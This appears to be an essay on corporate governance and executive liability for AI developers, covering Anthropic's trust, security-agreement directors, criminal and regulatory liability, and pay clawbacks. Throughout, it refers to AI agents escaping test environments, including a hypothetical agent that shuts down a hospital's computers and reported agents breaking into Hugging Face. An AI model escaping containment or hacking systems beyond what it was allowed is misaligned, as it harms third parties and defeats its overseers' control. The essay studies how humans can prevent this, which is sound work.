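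The episode prompted OpenAI to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Under the new structure, to dismiss Altman, the Foundation would have to go through OpenAI Group's board and replace its directors if they refused. Altman sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave much of the power to choose its directors to an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust holds Class T shares, which let it elect directors but give it no financial stake. Under the plan Anthropic described in September 2023, the Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then more as time passed and the company raised money, until it elected a majority. In April 2026, the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and Anthropic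 announced that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority.

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so an investor cannot remove a troublesome trustee. They must get advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company, but they cannot veto a particular model. If they heard of plans for a reckless test, they would have to either persuade the directors to stop it or replace those directors in time. Even directors chosen by the Trust owe their duties to Anthropic, not to the Trust or the public.

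A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority grows as the Trust gains power. Anthropic calls this a failsafe, and it has a reasonable case for one, because the Trust is an experiment and trustees who choose their own successors could go badly wrong. But the override means the Trust may fail to protect outsiders when they most need it. If the trustees backed a delay that would cost every investor a lot of money, the investors would have a shared reason to vote to remove the Trust's powers.

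Outsiders have no similar way to make the trustees act. The company and some groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, but a hospital cannot, even if an escaped agent shuts down its computers. The Trust is also not a charity, so probably no attorney general represents its beneficiaries as Jennings represents those of OpenAI's nonprofit.

If Anthropic listed its shares, the special shares would still exist. Stock exchanges generally stop listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' voting rights, but they allow unequal arrangements made before listing. Anthropic would therefore have good reason to settle the Trust's powers beforehand. It would have to disclose those powers to buyers of the shares, including the exact vote needed to override the trustees. A supermajority of all the shares would be harder to get with thousands of small shareholders, many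 of whom never vote. But investors who bought only for the financial return might press the board harder for fast releases.

### What xAI gave up

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. The company had dropped that status by May 2024, a few months after Musk began his legal campaign against OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its mission. The change became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it, citing state records.

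xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX, broke no promise to outsiders when it changed its legal form, because no outsider had a right to advance notice or to object. OpenAI, by contrast, would have to give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation agreed to change OpenAI Group's mission. Even a limited right like this might have made xAI explain the change, although its owners could still have gone ahead.

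The change may have made little difference to how xAI tested models, but it took away a legal argument that any cautious directors could have used for putting safety ahead of profit.

### Directors whom the Pentagon approves

The United States already gives some company directors a duty to the government. A company needs a security clearance to work on classified contracts, and a foreign owner could use its control to obtain secrets. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, can let such a company keep its clearance if the owner accepts limits on its control. The American subsidiary of BAE Systems, a British arms maker, operates under such an arrangement.

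Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner keeps representation on the board, but outside directors must outnumber its representatives. The owner nominates the outside directors, and the agency must approve them. They must be American citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the company or its owner. In addition to their ordinary duties as directors, they formally accept responsibility to the government for making sure the company follows the agreement.

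These directors and the cleared managers on the board form a government security committee, which supervises how the company handles classified information. The agency can inspect the committee's records and meets the directors at least once a year to review compliance. The owner can remove an outside director only with the agency's approval and an acceptable replacement. Where the risk is greater, the owner may have to transfer nearly all its voting power to approved citizens under a proxy agreement, keeping a say only in major matters such as a sale or bankruptcy.

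The outside directors can thus see what the company does with secrets and intervene, and the owner can't dismiss them for it. The agency rarely needs to take a director to court, because it can withdraw the clearance, which would cause the company to lose its classified work. The company pays the outside directors and normally indemnifies them, so the system relies more on their independence and the threat to the business than on making them pay damages personally.

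In the example group, the government could set similar terms before buying the developer's models, requiring three approved directors on the developer's board and a committee that must agree to any high-risk test. The parent couldn't remove those directors for refusing a test, but it might still retaliate by withholding chips. Existing security agreements require the agency's approval for services that the company shares with its foreign affiliates, such as computer systems or staff. A similar rule could partly address the risk of retaliation by stopping the parent from changing the developer's supply of computing without permission.

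Some parts would be harder to transfer. Officials mark a document as classified, so a director knows which rules apply to it, but people disagree about which AI tests are dangerous and what counts as adequate containment. A developer that didn't need government contracts could refuse the whole arrangement unless a statute made it a condition of training or releasing large models. A defense department that wants powerful hacking tools quickly might also approve directors who are happy to take risks. Having an independent safety regulator approve them instead would reduce this conflict of interest, but the regulator would need its own leverage over developers.

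### Who manages risk inside the company

An outsider with a right to information also needs to know whom at the company to ask. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria, drawn partly from risk management in aviation and nuclear power. The median score on governance was 20%. Seven developers scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero, and only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a post in detail.

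A developer that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 75% on governance. The gap between that score and developers' actual scores was the widest of the four areas the researchers examined, which suggests that developers could improve a good deal without any scientific advance. Appointing a risk officer, for example, is much easier than working out how to contain an agent that hacks. The researchers also found that most frameworks don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto, and use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. A director accused of ignoring such a framework can usually reply that it required nothing.

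Like the scores for the 2023 White House commitments, these scores are based on documents and may not reflect what the developers do. They also depend on judgment about how fully a framework meets each criterion.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks for much of what the frameworks lacked. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to allocate four kinds of responsibility for the most serious risks:

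- Oversight, for example by a committee of the board.
- Ownership of the risks, by members of senior management.
- Support and monitoring, for example by a chief risk officer who doesn't run the business being monitored.
- Assurance that the system works, for example by internal or external auditors.

Management must also give these people enough money, staff and computing power, and encourage employees to raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

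Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a developer a way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so officials can ask who was responsible for the risk of a particular test and expect a name or a job title. If nobody was, the European Commission can pursue the provider under the Act, but the code doesn't make managers personally liable to the Commission.

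### Would outsiders decide better?

Weiss's deeper objection to putting outsiders in charge is that they may be worse at recognizing danger. Unsafe decisions can come from a conflict of interest, when managers know the danger but want the money, or from a failure to recognize the danger. Directors with no stake in the company help with the conflict, but founders and engineers know far more about the models. A director who owns no shares could approve a badly contained test because the chief executive's explanation sounded convincing.

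This is a good argument for giving outsiders their own experts. California's memorandum lets the attorney general hire consultants at the Foundation's expense, but only to review the major corporate changes that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control. The provision doesn't cover hiring an expert to check a test environment for flaws.

Weiss also warns that unusual structures may drive away the capital and talent that responsible developers need. OpenAI's history partly supports him. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, agreed in 2025 to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could cut the sum to $20 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. Investors evidently dislike such structures enough to bargain over them, but this does not always stop them from investing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised many billions of dollars under structures that gave outsiders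 formal power.

Those who defended OpenAI's nonprofit control can point to the 2025 negotiations. OpenAI had planned to free its business from the nonprofit, as investors wanted. The attorneys general got it to change the plan because they had legal standing to challenge the restructuring and OpenAI wanted to avoid that. Their position weakened once the deal closed, which is a reason to write strong powers into such agreements while the company still needs officials to sign.

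A legislature could require every large developer to have a board safety committee, as Fan and Nguyen propose, instead of negotiating with each company. Listed American companies have needed a similar committee for audits since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It is made up of independent directors, hires the outside auditor and receives employees' complaints about the accounts. A safety committee with similar powers could hire the containment expert itself, so that the chief executive could not replace an expert who kept finding problems. But stock exchanges enforce the audit rule by threatening to delist companies, which has no effect on a developer that stays private.

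A mandatory committee would also leave the power to appoint directors with whoever holds it now, unless the law said otherwise. In the example group, the parent could fill the committee with directors it trusted to approve the Monday test. That would be much harder if a regulator had to approve those directors and any decision to remove them, as the Pentagon's security agency does. The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for a board committee, but nobody can force its signatories to appoint one.

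## When can an executive be punished personally?

Outsiders who cannot choose a developer's directors or block its tests may still be able to have the executive who ordered a dangerous test punished. Lawmakers and courts have five main ways of doing this, which differ mostly in what a prosecutor or regulator must prove about the executive's state of mind. The requirement ranges from proving that the executive lied deliberately to proving nothing about state of mind.

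### Taking part in the wrong

An officer who personally commits a wrong is liable for it, even when acting for the company. What the officer must have known or intended depends on the wrong. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the officer owed them a duty of care and was careless, whereas most crimes require knowledge or intent.

Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, learned in November 2016 that hackers had copied data on 57 million users and drivers. The FTC was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and Sullivan had testified about Uber's security ten days earlier. Instead of reporting the new breach, he arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. In 2022, a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means knowing about a felony and actively concealing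 it. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

Sullivan was convicted for hiding the breach, not for letting it happen. An AI executive who hid an escaped agent might be harder to convict. American law has no broad requirement for developers to disclose dangerous behavior by their models, according to CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. Prosecutors can charge obstruction only if there is an official inquiry. Misprision requires a person to have committed a felony, and an AI agent is not legally a person. But once a regulator asks the example chief executive whether the expert approved the test, a false answer could be a crime regardless of what the agent did.

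Making peace with the victim would not necessarily protect an executive. Sullivan argued that his agreement with the hackers had retroactively authorized their access, and the appeals court rejected this. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) points out that Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. That was sensible for a small company that depends on larger ones, but it would not make the break-in authorized.

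It is harder to convict an executive of ordering the test itself. One provision of the federal hacking law applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) suggests that a prosecutor could call it reckless to have a powerful model exploit software flaws with its safeguards deliberately switched off. But recklessness in this provision covers only the damage. The access itself must still be intentional, and the people who ran the test may have intended the agent to stay inside the test environment.

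The company benefits from the same gap because its criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees, as Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains. A prosecutor who cannot find a guilty person may therefore be unable to convict the company either. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised the problem of intent at a Senate hearing in September 2026 and urged Congress to impose strict liability on developers, which requires no proof of fault (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)).

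### Crimes of the responsible officer

Food and drug law already has a crime that requires no guilty mind. A company that holds or sells contaminated food breaks the law whether or not anyone knew about the contamination. The Supreme Court has twice upheld the conviction of a senior officer for such a violation by employees, in *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975). Prosecutors did not have to prove that the officer took part in the violation or knew about it, only that the officer had the authority to prevent or correct it and failed to do so. An officer who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defense.

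John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about it. His staff told him that they were dealing with the problem, but inspectors found rodents again two months later. Park was convicted and fined $250. He argued that he had relied on people he trusted, but the Supreme Court upheld the conviction, partly because an earlier infestation in Philadelphia had given him reason to doubt that his system worked.

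Jack and Peter DeCoster received much harsher sentences. They ran Quality Egg, an Iowa company whose eggs caused a nationwide salmonella outbreak in 2010. About 1,900 people had confirmed infections, and officials estimated that as many as 56,000 fell ill. The government did not claim that father or son knew the eggs were contaminated when the company sold them. Both pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, and the judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the prison sentences in 2016 by two votes to one. One judge in the majority relied on the trial judge's finding that the DeCosters had been negligent, and the dissenter thought they lacked the guilty mind that prison requires. So two of the three judges were unwilling to imprison an executive who was not personally at fault.

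A legislature could create the same kind of crime for AI by making it an offense to start a high-risk test without the expert's approval. The example chief executive might then be guilty even if the head of research had started the test without telling anyone, because a chief executive can set up a system in which nobody starts a test alone. A head of research who refused to schedule the test but was overruled by the chief executive could argue that they were powerless to stop it. Outside directors would probably avoid liability because they do not run tests.

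Penalties for executives convicted without proof of fault would have to stay fairly low. Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined crimes that don't require such proof to regulatory offenses with modest penalties. The maximum for a first offense under the food and drug law is a year in prison. A legislature that wanted a ten-year sentence for a reckless AI test would probably have to require proof of recklessness.

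### Signing under threat of prison

After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, Congress responded to accounting fraud with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the Act's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if they did so willfully.

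An executive who signs a false certification can still argue in his defense that he didn't know it was false, as the early cases at HealthSouth show. HealthSouth, a hospital company, had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars. Weston Smith, a former chief financial officer, pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification, and a judge sentenced him to 27 months in prison. Richard Scrushy, the chief executive, had also signed certifications, but his lawyers argued that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count.

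An early version of California's SB 1047, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in June 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to certify every year that they had complied with the bill's safety rules. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign under penalty of perjury. Those rules included following a written safety protocol, being able to shut the model down promptly, and not starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. A developer that wanted an exemption because its model could not be dangerous would also have had to certify the basis for that claim under penalty of perjury.

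Startup investors and founders were mostly wrong to warn that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee what a model would do. Perjury in California means willfully stating as true something one knows to be false, and the bill said that "reasonable assurance" of safety did not mean certainty. The bill also treated a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith as compliant if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other rules. But California law treats an unqualified statement of something one does not know to be true the same as a statement of something one knows to be false, so an officer who signed without checking might have committed perjury.

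Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones in August 2024, saying that opponents had misrepresented the provision. The change won over few of them. CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* counted the removal of the perjury penalty among amendments that addressed only peripheral problems with the bill.

In the example group, the chief executive ordered the test in May before the expert had finished, so a certificate like this would have forced them to admit the violation, refuse to sign, or commit a crime by signing falsely. A chief executive who knew nothing could sign honestly, but a prudent one would first ask the head of research for a signed statement, and the head of research would ask the engineers. These requests might reveal the January escape that the head of research had kept quiet about. But the certificate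 would come too late to stop that year's tests unless executives had to certify each risky test before it began.

### Named roles in British banking

Since 2016, British banks have had to name a senior manager for each important part of their business, and regulators must approve the person first. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can fine the manager for failing to take the steps someone in the job could reasonably be expected to take. They do not have to prove that the manager knew about the violation. Parliament originally required managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but it moved the burden of proof to the regulators in May 2016, two months after the regime began.

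TSB, a bank with more than five million customers, moved their accounts to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed at once, and TSB did not get back to normal until December. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' soundness, also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. TSB's Spanish parent also owned the system's supplier, and the regulator found that Abarca had not made sure TSB properly assessed whether the supplier was ready.

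The case applies well to AI, since a developer may also run its tests on computers that its parent maintains. A manager whom the regulator had approved as responsible for containment could not simply accept the parent's assurance that the test environment was sealed, but would have to ask what evidence supported it. If the agent escaped through a flaw that a competent check would have found, the regulator could fine the manager even if they had sincerely believed the assurance.

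A fine of £81,620 is small compared with the bank's, but it can end a career, and British rules prevent the bank from paying it. A senior manager who takes a decision that causes a bank to fail can also go to prison for up to seven years, if they knew of that risk and behaved far below the standard expected of someone in their position. No prosecutor appears to have brought this charge.

### Orders that bind officers

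A federal injunction against a company also binds the officers who have actual notice of it. If they disobey, or fail to do what they can to make the company obey, the judge can hold them in contempt. Civil contempt does not require bad intent, but there must be no fair ground for doubting that the order forbade what the officers did. The judge can fine them or jail them until they comply. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience and requires willfulness.

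Officers face a real risk of punishment even when a court order does not name them. In April 2025, a federal judge found that Apple had evaded an App Store injunction that named only the company. She asked prosecutors to consider criminal contempt charges against both Apple and Alex Roman, its vice president of finance, who she said had lied under oath.

Executives have less room to dispute their personal responsibility when a court order names them. One such order barred Jared Wheat, the chief executive of Hi-Tech Pharmaceuticals, from making unsupported claims about the company's diet pills. A judge in Atlanta found him in contempt and told him to recall the products, then jailed him and a colleague in 2014 for not doing so.

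Regulators can name executives in their orders too. The FTC's usual test is whether the person took part in the unlawful practice or had the authority to control it. In 2020, a hacker took data on about 2.5 million customers of Drizly, an alcohol delivery company. The FTC's final order of January 2023 named the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, along with the company. It imposed no fine, but it still applies to him if he changes jobs. For ten years, if he runs a business that collects data on more than 25,000 people, or is responsible for its information security, he must make sure it has a security program. FTC commissioner Christine Wilson dissented from the part of the order that covered Rellas. She thought the agency was substituting its judgment for the company's about what a chief executive should prioritize.

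An order like Rellas's would suit the AI industry because its leading executives often leave one developer to run or found another. A chief executive who let an AI agent escape might have to arrange independent containment checks at every developer they ran for the next decade. A new company they ran would then need these checks even if it had no record of violations and no statute required them.

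Florida's lawsuit against Sam Altman could produce a court order that names an AI executive. The state wants a temporary injunction barring OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). If the court granted it against Altman as well as the company, he could not easily claim that compliance was someone else's job. But the order would have to define "guardrails" precisely before a judge could jail anyone for leaving them out.

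### Do signatures and named roles change conduct?

In the summer of 2002, just before Sarbanes-Oxley, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of 947 large American companies to certify their recent accounts under oath. If certification told investors anything, share prices should have moved when a company certified its accounts or failed to. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no such reaction. But *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found share-price gains among the 42 bank holding companies that the order covered. Certification may tell investors more about banks because outsiders find their accounts hard to read, and AI developers are at least as opaque. These results reflect what investors learned and don't show whether certification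 made executives behave better.

*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008) comes closer to measuring behavior. Cohen, Dey and Lys examined thousands of companies from 1987 to 2005. Managers increasingly used accounting judgments to flatter their profits until 2002, then did so less and turned more to real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to pull sales into the current year. Sarbanes-Oxley changed much else at the same time, including the supervision of auditors, so the shift can't be attributed to the signatures alone. Still, it suggests that AI executives who had to certify that every high-risk test had an expert's approval might run more tests that fell just short of high risk.

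Evidence on the British regime is weaker. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reported that about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individuals' behavior. Those firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime. I expect that telling people in writing what they are responsible for has some effect, but the survey cannot show how large it is. The regime also burdens firms, and in July 2025 the British government announced plans to halve that burden.

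Authorities rarely punish individuals, whatever the rule. Brandon Garrett's *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015) examined 306 agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which American federal prosecutors let a company avoid conviction in return for payments and reforms. Prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of those cases. In some of the others, there may have been no guilty individual to charge, since a large company can break the law through many small failures. Even so, an executive weighing a six-week head start against the risk of prosecution would be right to think the risk is small.

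### The Hawley–Murphy bill

The AI Agent Accountability Act would change what prosecutors must prove when an AI agent hacks, with different standards for the people who run agents and the people who build them. According to MeriTalk, the bill would apply the federal hacking law to an operator who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. Developers without reasonable safeguards would be liable if they "knew, or had reason to know" that the agent could hack.

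This is broader than the plan Senator Hawley outlined in a newspaper article two days before the announcement. He wrote of charging companies that know their agents are capable of crime and fail to create reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. "Had reason to know" also covers a developer that should have known but did not, which is close to negligence. The difference may be small for the most advanced developers, because they test their models for hacking ability and publish the results, so they could hardly deny knowing about it. Most prosecutions would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

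The example developer both built and operated the agent that escaped, and under the bill a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone wanted the agent to enter the hospital's network. The chief executive's liability is less clear. The bill places its duties on operators and developers, so prosecutors would probably have to charge the chief executive under general criminal law, which punishes anyone who knowingly helps another commit a crime or conspires to commit it. A chief executive who ordered the test after reading the warning might be guilty under that law, but one who never asked about containment probably would not be, even though the company might be guilty because it had reason to know.

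Senator Murphy's promise of prison for the heads of AI companies therefore goes further than the bill's main provisions seem to support. Congress could fix this by adding that an officer commits the offense if they authorized the agent's use, or if they had the power to require safeguards and failed to do so.

The senators announced the bill on October 1, 2026, and it had not passed when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on November 9. Republicans at Hawley's hearing mostly stressed competition with China, as Roll Call reported, and President Trump opposes new AI regulation. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a commentary hostile to the bill, expressed doubt that it would advance so late in this Congress. If the bill does not pass before the Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

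RedState also compares the proposal to making a car manufacturer pay when robbers use its car to get away. The comparison has some force when a criminal misuses a released model, but it does not fit the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI was running the agents itself and nobody had told them to attack.

### Objections and replies

Personal punishment can produce scapegoats. The judge who sentenced Sullivan questioned why prosecutors had not charged Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time, whom Sullivan had told about the breach. Regulators fined TSB's chief information officer but announced no fine for its chief executive. An AI developer might likewise appoint a head of containment who has no power to stop a test. The best safeguard is to assign responsibilities before anything goes wrong, as British banks must, and to make the chief executive responsible for any that are not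 assigned to someone else. A regulator that approves the head of containment can also ask whether that person has the power to stop a test. A company could still blame a subordinate, but it would be easier to check whether the blame was deserved.

Fear of prison may also lead people to hide accidents. I find this the most serious objection for AI, because so much of what the public knows about escaped agents comes from the developers. Slabe recounts that Anthropic reviewed its own tests after the attack on Hugging Face and disclosed three intrusions that nobody had noticed. An executive who faced prosecution for those intrusions might have asked a lawyer before ordering the review. Supporters of personal liability can reply that the law should punish the cover-up more heavily than the accident, as it did with Sullivan, and reward prompt reporting. The good-faith clause in SB 1047 is a useful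 template, since it protected a developer that reported its mistake and stopped running the model. Such protection must be generous enough for a frightened executive to trust it, and it works better if the law also requires developers to report escapes.

Personal liability might make talented people leave or turn down the job. RedState warns of a chilling effect on American companies in a race with China. Evidence from other industries suggests that liability raises companies' costs more than it drives people away. British banks still fill their senior roles, and after Sarbanes-Oxley American companies generally had to pay directors more and spend more on insuring them. A worse possibility is that cautious executives leave first and reckless ones stay. Holding executives liable only if they failed to take reasonable care reduces this danger, because careful people have less to fear than under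 strict liability. They might still worry that a jury would judge a sensible precaution by the disaster that followed.

The unpredictability of AI models is another obstacle. Just Security points out that generative AI can depart from its creator's intent, which makes it hard to treat the system as a mere tool of its operator. Participants in a congressional panel in October 2026 warned against assuming criminal intent in a developer simply because its agent broke the law (Keith (2026), in *Panel*). Slabe accepts much of this. He proposes that a company should commit a crime when its AI system causes serious harm, unless it proves that it took reasonable precautions. A developer that had prepared well would not be guilty if its system escaped in a way nobody could have predicted. His offense applies to companies, and extending its reversed burden of proof to individuals who could go to prison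 would be much more controversial. Australian workplace law offers another approach for individuals. Under some of its manslaughter offenses, officers whose negligence causes a worker's death face up to 25 years in prison.

Foreseeability also depends on how precisely one describes the event. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face to learn about their own test. But it was foreseeable before July 2026 that an agent trained to break into computers might break out of a badly sealed environment, and every developer has known this since.

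Legislators can avoid much of the argument by punishing the human decision instead of the model's behavior. An opinion piece in Common Dreams compares testing without safeguards to drunk driving, which is a crime even if the driver gets home safely. Under such a rule, the example chief executive would commit the offense on Monday morning, when the test began without the expert's approval. The prosecutor would need the order to start the test and the date of the expert's report, but would not have to prove that anyone could have predicted where the agent would go.

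## Can contracts and pay bind an executive?

Prosecutors can punish an executive only for what a legislature has already made illegal, but an agreement can cover more because the executive consents to it. A government department that wants to buy the example developer's models could ask the chief executive to promise personally that no risky test will start before the expert approves it, and to accept losing money or the job if one does. The value of such a promise depends mostly on who decides whether the executive broke it and who ends up paying.

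### Signing as a person

The chief executive could sign the department's contract twice, once for the developer and once as an individual. The second signature might stand under these words:

> The Chief Executive personally promises the Department not to order or allow a high-risk test before the Independent Expert has approved the containment in writing. If the Chief Executive breaks this promise, the Chief Executive will pay the Department $10 million. No company in the group will reimburse the payment or insure against it.

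If the two sides disagree about whether the chief executive broke the promise, a court decides. The developer's board cannot waive the promise, because it belongs to the department. The $10 million is the weak point, because its main purpose is deterrence, so a court could treat it as a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

Lenders on commercial property use a similar promise. The borrower is often a company that owns a single building, and the lender agrees to take only the building if the borrower defaults. But the person behind the company signs what lawyers call a "bad boy" guarantee, which makes that person liable for the lender's losses, or even the whole loan, if they commit fraud, divert the rent or put the company into bankruptcy. Honest owners can sign without much worry because they control whether any of this happens. An AI executive would likewise find it easier to guarantee that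 no test will start early than that no agent will ever escape. A lender has an obvious loss to claim, but the department might struggle to identify one if the agent never touched its own computers.

A regulator can avoid this problem if a statute backs the promise. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, can accept a written undertaking from an individual. If it believes the person has broken the undertaking, it can ask a court to order them to comply, give up any profit from the breach and compensate anyone who lost money. A hospital could therefore receive compensation, but only if ASIC chose to go to court. Regulators usually get such undertakings after something has gone wrong, when the individual wants to avoid a lawsuit. To get one earlier, they must offer something in return, such as permission to run the test.

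### Losing the job

An employment contract can make an unapproved test "cause" for dismissal. A chief executive dismissed for cause typically loses severance pay and any unvested shares, which the company has promised but the executive has not yet earned. The board normally decides whether there is cause.

In 2019, McDonald's board dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, over a relationship with an employee, but labelled the dismissal "without cause", so he kept pay worth tens of millions of dollars. The company later concluded that he had lied about other relationships and sued him. In 2021, he returned cash and shares worth $105 million. The company had a claim because he had deceived the board. If the example board knew all about the early test and still chose "without cause", its decision would be harder to reopen.

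Anthropic agreed severance terms with its leaders in October 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, could each receive up to 24 months' salary and faster vesting of some shares in certain circumstances. At their current salaries, 24 months' pay is about $2.8 million each. Whether a safety breach would cost them their severance depends on how the agreements define those circumstances.

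### Cancelling pay and getting it back

A company can defer part of an executive's pay for several years and cancel it if it learns of a breach. It can also reserve a right, often called a clawback, to recover pay the executive has already received. Cancelling is easier because the company still holds the money. With a clawback, the executive may have spent the pay or paid tax on it, and California, where many AI developers are based, generally forbids employers to take back wages they have paid.

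Executives can collect large sums before their firm fails. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) how much the top five executives at each of two failed investment banks received from cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008. The total was about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman Brothers, although the executives also lost a great deal when the shares collapsed.

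A board can usually waive a pay condition, because the contract is between the company and the executive. It may want to if its directors approved the release date, since announcing that the chief executive's decision was a breach would invite questions about their own. At Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened accounts without customers' permission, the board took no pay from the chief executive, John Stumpf, until a week after senators questioned him in public in September 2016. By the following April, it had cancelled or recovered about $136 million from Stumpf and the head of the division responsible, which the contracts had allowed from the start.

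The department could get around a reluctant board by having the expert or a regulator decide whether a breach occurred, and by requiring its own consent to any waiver. American securities law takes the choice away from the board when a listed company has to correct its accounts. The company must then recover any bonus that its executives received over the previous three years because of the wrong figures, even if they did nothing wrong. The board can refuse only for narrow reasons, such as when recovery would cost more than it brought in. But the rule wouldn't apply to an escaped agent, which doesn't make the accounts wrong, and it doesn't cover shares that vest simply because the executive stays.

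Prosecutors can also give the board a reason to recover pay. Under a program the US Department of Justice began in 2023, a company that recovered pay from wrongdoers could deduct the amount from its criminal fine.

### Dudley's performance bond

In *Enhancing Financial Stability by Improving Culture in the Financial Services Industry* (2014), William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposed that senior managers and the staff who take significant risks should pay a large part of their bank's fines out of their own deferred pay. This would take the decision away from the board. American banks had paid more than $100 billion in fines since 2008, and almost all of it came from their shareholders.

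Under his plan, the bank would defer some of their pay as a debt it owes them. None of it would vest for perhaps five years, and it would then vest evenly over another five, because illegal conduct can take a decade to surface and lead to a fine. If a regulator imposed a large fine, the bank would take much of it from this pool of deferred pay, and shareholders would pay the rest. The bank would then hold back more of everyone's current pay until the pool was full again. Former employees' deferred pay would stay at risk too.

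The regulator's fine triggers the loss, so no director has to accuse a colleague. Dudley also expected people to watch one another, since anyone's misconduct could cost everyone money. That seems right for small problems, but once a problem is large enough to attract a heavy fine, everyone in the pool has a reason to hide it from the regulator. An AI version would probably need to let anyone who reported the problem early keep their share.

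Young traders have little deferred pay to lose, so Dudley wanted them to risk a permanent ban from the industry instead. AI developers would have less need of such a ban because their employees have more pay to defer. According to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026), OpenAI has about 4,000 employees, which at that average puts the total at around $6 billion. A pool of deferred pay that held even a quarter of that would exceed the fine on the example developer.

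A bond can also be a separate sum that the executive puts up personally. California notaries, for instance, must file a $15,000 bond. If a notary's misconduct harms someone, the company that issued the bond pays the victim and then recovers the money from the notary. An AI executive's bond would have to be thousands of times larger. The issuer would decide whether to pay, or a court would if the issuer disputed the claim. The developer's board would have no say. The issuer might also refuse to cover an executive with a reckless record, because its own money would be at risk.

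### Does it make people more careful?

Dudley gave reasons for preferring debt to shares but no data, and the nearest test comes from the financial crisis. *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (2015), by Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal, compared American banks by how their chief executives held their wealth in the company in 2006. Banks whose chief executives held more debt, such as pensions and deferred pay, relative to shares had a lower risk of default and performed better in the crisis. But cautious banks may have chosen to pay people this way, so the debt itself may not have caused the difference.

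Shares did not have the same effect. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that banks did no better, and perhaps did worse, when their chief executives' interests matched those of shareholders. The executives lost heavily on their own shares, so the prospect of loss had not been enough to make them careful. A shareholder gains when a gamble succeeds, whereas a lender to the company gets back the same amount however well the gamble goes.

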